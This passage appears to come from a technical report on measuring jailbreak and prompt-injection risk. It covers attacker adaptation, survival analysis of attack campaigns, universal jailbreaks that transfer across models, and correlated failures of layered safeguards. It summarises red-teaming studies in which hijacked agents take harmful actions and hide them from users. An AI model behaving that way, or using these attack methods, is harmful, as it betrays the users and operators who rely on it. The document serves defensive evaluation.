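Suppose an attacker tries ten new requests in ten wordings each. Each of the 100 prompts has a 2% chance of exceeding 1%, so treating them as independent gives an 87% chance that at least one does. With θ at 0.2, they count as 20 independent prompts, and the chance is 33%. Counting by request gives nearly the same answer, because 4% of requests have a dangerous wording and the chance of finding at least one such request among ten is 34%.

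The value of θ applies only to prompts grouped in the same way as those in the test. If the attacker sent 100 different requests, each in one wording, there would be no clusters and 87% would be correct. All rewordings of a single request form one cluster, however many there are, and no fixed θ describes them. The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested probably form loose clusters, since two wordings of one request can differ in effectiveness by a factor of a million.

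Ignoring clusters in deployment overstates the risk, while ignoring them in the test makes the results look more precise than they are. In the example, the 20 dangerous prompts out of 1,000 come from only four requests out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for four out of 100 is 1.1% to 9.9%, whereas 20 out of 1,000 independent prompts would give 1.2% to 3.1%. The line through the ten highest scores has the same weakness. If all ten come from one request, the line shows how rewording affects that request's score but little about other requests.

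### Attack methods missing from the test

Suppose that a certain kind of prompt makes up a share s of the test distribution and a share d of deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum give the probability that m test prompts include none of that kind while N deployment prompts include at least one:

(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − d)^N].

If the kind makes up one prompt in 10,000 in both testing and deployment, a test of 1,000 prompts followed by a deployment of 100,000 has a 90% chance of this outcome. A larger test would lower that chance. But for an attack method that nobody has invented by the time of the test, s is zero, the first factor is 1, and no number of test prompts will reveal it. If one deployment prompt in a million later uses the method, ten million prompts will almost certainly include it.

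Test prompts that closely resemble real traffic can still fail to predict the most dangerous prompt in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have arbitrarily different extremes. Their construction replaces about two prompts in every N with far more dangerous ones. This hardly changes the distribution, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of N deployment prompts will be one of these more dangerous prompts.

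In a milder shift in the password experiment, the test prompts came only from the weakest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Fine-tuning with the same split improved the forecasts about as much as it had without the shift, but it required samples of the stronger attacks in advance.

A developer can allow for a limited shift between test prompts and real ones by forecasting for a larger deployment. If real prompts exceed any given high score at most ten times as often as test prompts do, a forecast for ten times as many prompts accounts for the shift. In the earlier example, this would raise the figure for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to 1.7%. A new attack method can exceed any such limit by reaching scores that the tested kinds of prompt never reach.

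Jones and colleagues do not account for changes in the distribution of prompts or for attackers who adapt. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would make it less dependent on the original test. A new attack method would then affect the forecast once its prompts appeared among the highest scores, but attackers would already be using it by then.

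## Attackers who learn from failed attempts

In the forecasts so far, success rates stay fixed as the attacker keeps trying. An adaptive attacker uses earlier results or knowledge of the safeguard to change the next attempt. A refusal can show which part of a prompt triggered it, and a filter that blocks one wording but passes another gives a clue to what it detects. If the attacker uses that information well, the conditional success rate rises with each failure.

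Suppose the rate on a request starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per attempt. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.002)…(1 − 0.100) ≈ 99.5%.

| Attempts | Rate stays at 0.1% | Rate rises by 0.1 points per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 73% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.5% |

A slightly longer test doesn't solve the problem. A tester who measured 5.4% success within 10 attempts and compounded that rate would forecast 42% within 100 attempts.

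Learning also reduces the benefit of a stronger safeguard. While the success rates per attempt are small, the chance that all k attempts fail depends on the sum of those rates. This sum grows in proportion to k if the rate is constant, but roughly in proportion to k² if the rate rises steadily. If a safeguard cuts every rate tenfold, an attacker with a constant rate needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, while an attacker with a steadily rising rate needs only about √10, or 3.2, times as many.

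Differences between requests have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all requests follow the rising curve and the other half never break. The conditional rate across all requests starts at 0.05%, peaks at about 1.25% around the 40th attempt, and falls to 0.06% by the 100th, because nearly all the requests still unbroken by then are unbreakable. After the peak, a tester would see the rate fall even though the attacker's chances on every breakable request were still improving.

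### Published safeguards under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these safeguards, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests with fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop that proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. They built three automated versions, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and chose the one they expected to work best against each safeguard. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

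Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the safeguards. For two that rely on extra prompting, the rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search was less successful against the PIGuard filter (71%) and MELON (76%), which runs the model a second time to check for hijacked actions. When the attacker also knew how MELON worked, the rate against it rose to 95%.

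On a selected subset of scenarios and safeguards, at least one human participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Because one success by anyone counted for the whole group, the 100% rate is weak evidence of what one person could do.

These results show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of security, but they don't measure how much attackers learn per attempt. The adaptive attackers had many more tries than the fixed ones, and their search against the filters also used each filter's confidence score. The jump from 1% to 95% therefore reflects the combined effect of repetition, feedback and extra information.

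### Attackers trained in advance

Attackers can also learn before a campaign begins. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a browser agent, so that it learned from its own successes and failures. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later system that trained against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. Training rewarded the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks.

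In a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts either made, so the gap could reflect more attempts by GPT-Red as well as better ones.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first refined its attacks on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. Failed attempts on a simulation don't appear in the real system's logs, so an operator who counted only the failures in those logs would underestimate how much the attacker had practiced.

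OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the Sol version fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This rate is an average over all attempts in environments held out from training. The average doesn't show how many environments had at least one successful attack, so compounding it over repeated attempts wouldn't give the risk for a particular environment.

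The order of training also matters. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so it had no chance to adapt to the defenses GPT-5.6 learned. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better. The fixed attacks in Gray Swan's July benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 on 3.1% of single attempts, about 60 times as often as GPT-Red's attacks, although the benchmark used indirect injections and the two tests aren't directly comparable.

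### Learning or just more tries

An attacker who gets more tries should do better even without learning anything, so a test for learning should compare the attacker's success rate with that of the same number of independent attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time within five conversational turns, against 35% in a single turn, and attributes the improvement to adaptation. But if five attempts each had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Learning may still have helped, because requests differ in difficulty and five plain retries would probably have succeeded less than 88% of the time. Running those retries is the only way to find out whether the feedback helped.

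*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) found that multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn ones, once the comparison accounted for what attackers learn from refusals. *MT-JailBench* (2026) partly supports this. It found that repeated sampling from one strategy could rival a deliberately varied set of strategies, given a strong model to write the prompts and good control of the conversation. Both arms of that comparison used the same refinement procedure, so it shows that elaborate variety may be unnecessary but doesn't test whether feedback helps.

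The technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares sequential attackers with a baseline that makes independent queries. Both succeeded more often as the number of queries grew. The baseline used a prompted model without GPT-Red's training, so a difference between it and GPT-Red can't be attributed to feedback alone.

In studies that report success by turn, successful attacks tend to succeed early. In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacker trained in multi-turn persuasion jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B on 67.2% of requests in the first turn, 78.3% within two turns and 79.7% within three. The success rate among requests that had not yet succeeded therefore fell from 67% in the first turn to 34% in the second and 7% in the third. *ADVERSA* (2026) recorded only four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, three of them in the first round. Only one of the four followed a change of approach after a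 refusal.

Franco (2026) ran a much larger test on recent models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, using automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counting a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. One attack was a tree search, which tries several prompts, keeps the promising ones and revises them over three rounds. Another reworded each request once, using a persuasion technique and no feedback.

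| Requests broken | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with feedback | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive prompt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |

Searching gave a large advantage on Fable 5 and a small one on Fable 5.1. The comparison is less certain because a newer attacker model ran the tests on Fable 5.1.

Franco also tried six fixed ways of disguising each request, such as encoding it. These succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Each attempt here is one disguised prompt, whereas an attempt by tree search is a whole campaign of several prompts. Comparing the two per request narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Even if every success had been on a different request, the six disguises together would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

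About half of the tree search's successes came in its first round. On Fable 5, the attacker's own scorer counted 3.2% of requests as successes in round one. Among requests that had not yet succeeded, the rate then averaged about 1.5% per round over the next two rounds. Franco concludes that further iterations gain the attacker little. That is reasonable for a three-round search, but we would also expect the rate to fall if the attacker were learning and the easy requests had already succeeded. Three rounds are too few to predict how a campaign of hundreds of attempts would turn out.

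### What system cards count as an attempt

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, reports tests in which the model operated a computer while Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, attacked it. When the model used extended thinking (reasoning before it acts) and had no extra safeguards, Shade's success rate was 17.8% for one attempt. Given 200 attempts to refine the attack, Shade succeeded at least once on 78.6% of its goals. Extra safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

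At a constant 17.8% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th attempt, and at 9.7% it would pass 99% by the 46th. The measured figures stayed well below 99% even after 200 attempts with an adaptive attacker. They match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of the 14 in Anthropic's later version of the test. The rest withstood every attempt, though some might still break with more attempts or a better attacker. Adaptation helps only if the attacker can tell from failures which changes are worth making, and an attacker who gets the same firm refusal each time may learn almost nothing.

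The single-attempt figure probably isn't the success rate on first attempts. One try at each of 14 scenarios can't produce 17.8%, so the figure must average over more tries. Anthropic states in its July card for Opus 5 that the equivalent figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Such an average can't serve as h_1, the starting point for the conditional rates, because it includes attempts made late in the search and repeated successes on scenarios the attacker has already broken.

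What counts as an "attempt" also varies within the July card. In the computer-use test, the attacker could optimize directly against the 14 scenarios. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against the new models. The browser test used ten attacks from professional red-teamers for each of 129 scenarios. The table gives results with extended thinking and without extra safeguards. It lists Claude Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5 because Anthropic applies Mythos 5's agentic-safety results to Fable 5.

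| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Compounding the attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 59% |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Computer use, Mythos 5 | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 (29%) | 81% |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
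| Browser, Mythos 5 | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) | 97% |

The formula overstates the risk, as it does for fixed attacks. The overstatement is largest for Opus 5 on computer use, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In the coding test, adding a safeguard that inspects incoming data reduced the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase may be due to chance. In the browser test, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards stopped every attack on both models.

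Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't optimize against the exact system they will face and are more likely to be detected if they make repeated attempts. The tests may still understate the risk from attackers who have better methods or make more than 200 attempts.

### Campaigns as the unit of measurement

If each request has a fixed success rate, the same set of results is equally likely in any order. Statisticians call such results exchangeable, and the beta-binomial forecasts described earlier rely on this property. In an adaptive search, the fiftieth attempt depends on the 49 before it, so its result isn't interchangeable with the first.

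Drawing 10 results at random from a record of 100 attempts, a common shortcut, therefore overestimates a learning attacker's chance of success within the first 10. The random draw includes late, well-informed attempts. In the example at the start of this section, if the attacker keeps improving after a success, the draw would give about 40%, while the true figure for the first 10 attempts is 5.4%.

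The safer approach is to treat each campaign as one observation and restart the search from scratch to get another. If separate campaigns against the same request are independent, the compounding formula applies, with the success rate of a whole campaign in place of p. For example, if three campaigns each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%.

With only one campaign per request, evaluators can't tell whether it failed because the request was hard or because the attacker was unlucky. An attacker who commits early to a poor approach may use all 200 attempts without success on a request that a second campaign would break quickly. Running two or three campaigns per request would show how much the outcome depends on luck.

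A restarted campaign is an independent replicate only if the attacker retains nothing from the previous one. Shared training can also make campaigns dependent. In Anthropic's coding test, a single trained attacker ran all 40 campaigns, so all of them depended on what it had learned or failed to learn in training. Measuring how much this matters would require training several attackers separately.

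### Survival models for unfinished campaigns

Many campaigns end without a success because the attacker runs out of time or money. Ignoring these campaigns can make a weak attack look strong. *SIR* (2026), for example, compares two adaptive attacks by the average number of tries until the first success, counting only tasks that each attack broke within 10 tries. Its own attack needed about half as many tries and also broke many more tasks.

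The average number of tries among successful runs can also make an attack look almost as fast as one with five times its success rate. An attack with a constant 5% chance of success per try needs 20 tries on average, but when runs stop after 10 tries, the successful ones average 5.1. With a constant 1% chance, the averages are 100 and 5.4.

Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as patients' survival times, includes the unfinished campaigns. A campaign that stops after 10 failures is censored at 10: the attacker would have needed more than 10 attempts, but nobody knows how many more. The conditional success rate is what survival analysts call the hazard, and it can rise or fall as the campaign goes on. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it at each attempt from the campaigns still running:

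P(success within k attempts) ≈ 1 − (1 − d_1/n_1)(1 − d_2/n_2)…(1 − d_k/n_k),

where n_j is the number of campaigns that reach attempt j without a success and d_j is the number that succeed on it.

Suppose that 20 of 100 campaigns succeed within 10 attempts, 40 run out of money and stop after the 10th, and 8 of the remaining 40 succeed by the 20th. The estimated chance of success within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Counting the stopped campaigns as permanent failures would give 28%, and leaving them out would give 47%.

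The method assumes that campaigns that stop early would have done about as well as those that continue. If attackers give up on requests that look hopeless, this assumption fails and the estimate is too high. Account bans, discussed in a later section, can also violate it.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to jailbreaks of AI agents. The study used 44 harmful tasks, each phrased in four ways. For each phrasing, an automated attacker tried up to 10 strategies and stopped at the first success. Each strategy was a conversation of up to 10 turns, in which the attacker adapted to refusals. The study measured time in strategies, so each time step is a whole conversation rather than a single prompt.

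Final success rates don't show how quickly attacks succeed, so Talokar and colleagues also add up the cumulative success rates after each of the 10 strategies. If attacks on two models both reach a final success rate of 60%, but every success comes on the first strategy for one model and on the tenth for the other, the totals are 6.0 and 0.6.

The comparison between languages used a Cox proportional hazards model, which gives each task its own baseline hazard and estimates how much a language multiplies it. The baseline can change freely from one strategy to the next. This avoids assuming a constant success rate or equally difficult tasks, but assumes that the multiplier stays the same throughout a campaign. Compared with English, attacks in Telugu had 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard on the model Qwen3-Next, and attacks in Urdu had 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard on Gemini 3 Flash (95% confidence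 intervals). GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences.

Other models let the hazard depend on the conversation so far. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does this for conversations of up to eight turns, using measures such as how far the discussion has drifted in meaning. It predicts an AI model's first wrong answer under pressure, not a jailbreak, but the same approach could show which kinds of response tend to precede a successful attack.

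A survival curve from one campaign per request can't separate learning from differences in difficulty between requests. A steady hazard of 1% per attempt, measured among requests not yet broken, could mean that all requests are equally hard and the attacker learns nothing, or that learning offsets the growing difficulty of the requests that remain. Repeating the campaigns on the same requests helps distinguish these cases, because if requests differ in difficulty, those that broke quickly the first time should tend to break quickly again. A more direct test of learning is to run the same attacker with and without access to the model's responses, for the same number of attempts on the same requests.

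## Weaknesses shared across requests, users and models

When one person finds a jailbreak and posts it online, thousands of others can use it instead of finding their own. Their attempts then depend on the same weakness, and a single fix can stop them all. Attempts also share a weakness when a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a prohibited area, or when an attack developed on one model also works on another.

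### One jailbreak for a whole area

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks. They made 1,000 by combining known techniques at random and 500 by combining them on the advice of an experienced red-teamer. They used 72 requests in each of five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

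Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no harmful answers to the 72 chemical requests when each was tried ten times without a jailbreak. It answered at least 54 of them with any one of the universal jailbreaks that the researchers found for that area. The success rate of someone who had such a jailbreak could not be estimated from the 720 failed attempts without one.

The random combinations included 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and 63 for Grok 4.5, most of which worked in only one area. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. But they left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and the trade outlet CybersecAsia reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours.

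Anthropic's testers look for universal jailbreaks more directly. Red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had to find one strategy that worked on eight requests. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used ten requests and 405 invited participants. If a strategy had an independent 50% chance of working on each request, it would work on all eight only 0.4% of the time. A strategy that works on all eight therefore almost certainly exploits a weakness that the requests share.

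### A common-cause model

Suppose a model has a shared weakness with probability q. If it does, every attempt succeeds at a high rate H, and if it doesn't, every attempt succeeds at a low rate L. Once we know which case applies, attempts are independent. The average success rate is p = qH + (1 − q)L, and

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − q(1 − H)^n − (1 − q)(1 − L)^n.

This resembles the earlier mixture of easy and hard requests, except that switching to another request no longer helps the attacker, because one draw sets the rate for every request and every attacker.

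To see how much the number of successes can vary, score each attempt 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the n individual variances plus a covariance for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of attempts. If any two attempts have correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p), so the total is

np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

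In the common-cause model, the covariance between two attempts equals the variance of the success rate itself, so

ρ = q(1 − q)(H − L)² / [p(1 − p)].

Small correlations matter because of the term (n − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.02 raises the variance by 2% with two attempts, but makes it 21 times as large with 1,000 attempts.

### Any breach or a mass breach

Suppose 1,000 attackers make one attempt each, with an average success rate of 0.1%. The table compares independent attempts with three kinds of dependence. In the mild case, there is a 1% chance of a shared weakness that raises the success rate to 5%. In the severe case, there is a 0.1% chance of one that raises it to 50%. In both cases, the success rate without the weakness is 0.05%. In the fully coupled case, the attempts all succeed or all fail.

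| | Independent | Mild weakness | Severe weakness | Fully coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (ρ) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Expected successes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 5 | 16 | 32 |
| Chance of at least one success | 63% | 40% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

As in the earlier example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, correlation lowers the chance of at least one breach and raises the chance of a mass breach. Which matters more depends on the harm. If a single answer, such as usable instructions for a weapon, is enough to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one success is the better measure. For fraud or data theft through hijacked agents, the number of successes matters more.

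Correlation between attempts doesn't change the average damage if damage is proportional to the number of breaches. But damage may grow faster than that, because defenders who can handle ten incidents may be overwhelmed by a thousand. If it grows with the square of the number of breaches, expected damage is proportional to the variance of that number plus the square of its mean. For 1,000 attempts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, expected damage is about twice the damage from a single breach if the attempts are independent, and 1,000 times if they all succeed or fail together.

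Correlation also helps an attacker who needs several answers. If a project depends on eight requests, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting all eight is one in 100 million if the outcomes are independent and 10% if they all succeed or fail together. Anthropic makes the related point, in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harmful task.

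These comparisons hold the average success rate fixed, but in practice the rate rises when someone discovers the weakness. Attackers succeed at the low rate before the discovery, and everyone who knows about the weakness succeeds at the high rate afterwards. The table's lower chance of at least one breach is therefore no reason to prefer a shared weakness.

More attempts on the same model can't show q, the probability that a model has such a weakness, because the weakness is either present for all of them or absent for all of them. If no tester finds the weakness, they measure only the low rate, however many attempts they make. Estimating q would require results from many models or versions, and those may share weaknesses too.

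### A prompt-injection competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition, run by Gray Swan, that shows this kind of dependence. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its graphical interface.

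Each attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The organizers turned off additional filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

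Participants succeeded on 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging and submitted a quarter of them. The rates count the rest as failures.

The successes were clustered in certain scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, and differences in difficulty probably explain much of the rest.

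Methods also carried over between scenarios. The researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text and found that 63 of them came from one template. A single participant had submitted all 63, and with small changes the template had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Such clusters make the published uncertainty ranges too narrow. For tool-use scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow implies about 90,000 independent attempts, or about 190 per participant if they were split evenly. With that split, a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same person would make the variance more than ten times as large and the interval more than three times as wide.

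For every model, the total number of successes grew roughly in a straight line. A blog post on the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. But the total includes repeated successes in scenarios that participants had already broken, so the conditional success rate on each scenario could have been falling. The straight line also doesn't show that attempts were independent, because an average over more than a hundred attackers can look steady even if each attacker's successes come in bursts.

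To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally broken:

| Attacks that originally broke | Success when rerun on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

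An attack that breaks a model once doesn't always work when repeated on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. So the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on other models about as reliably as attacks on robust models worked when repeated.

The rerun is limited evidence for Dziemian's inference that an attacker who can crack the most robust model can probably crack the others too. Only 44 attacks in the rerun came from Opus 4.5, which failed in relatively few scenarios, and other models were probably easy to break in those scenarios as well. Some participants may also have developed their attacks on weaker models before trying them on Opus. A fairer comparison would rerun attacks from different source models in the same scenarios.

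Someone who tries one attack on five models has fewer than five independent chances. Combining the models' success rates as if the attempts were independent would usually overstate the chance that the attack works on at least one of them.

### Why attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) link the transfer of jailbreaks between models to how similarly the models represent text internally, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They gave 20 open-weight models the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and sampled ten responses to each. To measure similarity, they fed each pair of models 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how often the same prompts were close together in both models' internal states.

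They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. It predicted success well for every highly similar pair. Results were mixed for dissimilar pairs, so models can share weaknesses without being similar by this measure.

This correlation could arise because similar models have similar safety training, so the researchers also changed the similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. To preserve the imitator's safeguards, they also trained it on its own refusals. In one pair, the training raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator then worked more often on the original, which had not changed. This is good evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, though the researchers tried only three pairs and the training may also have changed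 other things.

The strength of the attack probably contributes to the lopsided results in Gray Swan's competition. Similarity between models can't explain them, because it is the same in both directions. An attack that can overcome the safeguards of Opus 4.5 may be stronger than it needs to be against a weaker model, while one that barely works on the weaker model may not be strong enough for Opus 4.5.

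Some attacks depend on quirks of one model family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized text on the small model Qwen3-4B and reran it on other models, using 20 tasks on which the text had worked at least sometimes. Text optimized for a single task succeeded 61% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 25% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Text optimized across tasks did worse on Qwen3-4B (48%) but better on Qwen3-32B (36%). Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models are harder to attack in general, so the drop reflects stronger safeguards as well as differences between families.

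Attacks in ordinary language or code may transfer more widely because they rely on habits that many models share. *NameTrap* (2026) used misleading variable names to make coding agents write insecure code. Across 261 combinations of a coding agent and a pair of models, names chosen with the first model caused the second to write a particular security flaw in 171. In 68 of those 171, the names worked better on the second model than on the first. But a combination counted if even one completion contained the flaw, so the 171 include some very unreliable attacks.

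An attacker's skill can transfer between models even when no particular prompt does. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra and then used it against six models it had not trained on. With a single attempt, it outperformed a fixed attack on all six. The attempts on those models share a cause because they come from the same trained attacker.

### Jumps after publication and patches

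A shared weakness affects later attempts only after someone has found it, so the chance that attackers can use one depends on how long people have been looking. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. A stronger safeguard may therefore delay the discovery of a weakness without preventing it.

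Success rates can then jump. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants found templates that worked in many scenarios. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this risk by rating how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one kept confidential by a trusted researcher gets zero. A confidential report gives the developer time to fix the weakness while few people can use it.

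A patch lowers the success rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access, though it considered the bypass minor because it allowed only routine defensive work. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1.

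That figure applies to one technique, and attackers can switch to others. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch them, so they rebuilt the underlying methods with new wording. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, but the researchers didn't measure the rate. A new version can also be safer in one area but not in another. In the FAR.AI tests, expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biological requests fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, while each of the other four areas had at least as many as before.

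How much a patch achieves also depends on how different the known jailbreaks are. Timm and colleagues estimate the effective number of distinct jailbreaks with a formula that contains the same bracket as the variance. For n equally effective jailbreaks whose techniques overlap by an average of ρ, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 have an effective number of only 1.8. The researchers therefore raise their estimate of how hard a jailbreak is to find. This is questionable, because a random search is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The effective number is more useful to a developer, because one patch might stop all ten near-copies but would probably miss most of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

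Testers shouldn't pool attempts from before and after a jump. Suppose a technique succeeds 0.1% of the time before publication, 20% while a working version is public and 0.2% after a patch:

| Period | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Public and unpatched | 100 | 20 | Nearly 100% |
| After the patch | 1,000 | 2 | 18% |
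| All periods pooled | 2,100 | 23 | 67% |

The pooled rate of 1.1% is wrong for every period. It overstates the current risk almost fourfold, and it would have badly understated the risk while the jailbreak was public. A tester who records the date and the versions of the model and its safeguards can estimate the rate for each period separately. If attempts are independent within each period, the earlier formula for attempts with different success rates gives the overall risk.

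This works for past periods whose dates are known. For a forecast, nobody knows when the next jailbreak will appear or how long it will stay unpatched. That uncertainty affects all the attackers at once, so the forecast has to compound the risk for each possible set of dates and then average the results, just as the common-cause model averages over whether a weakness exists.

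## Whether layered safeguards fail together

Safeguards can share weaknesses too. Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A system might screen the prompt, train the model to refuse, and check the response before the user sees it. If the layers' misses are independent, their miss rates multiply, so three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that researchers recommend stacking safeguards, reasoning that different ones probably make unrelated mistakes, but had not tested this on any pair.

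### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose that two layers see the same inputs and miss attacks with probabilities p1 and p2. For each attack, score a layer 1 if it misses and 0 if it catches. The covariance between the two scores is the probability that both layers miss, minus p1·p2. The failure correlation φ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives

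P(both miss) = p1·p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The identity is exact, because it only restates the definition of φ. Multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer when φ is zero.

| Failure correlation (φ) | Joint miss rate, layers at 10% each | Joint miss rate, layers at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

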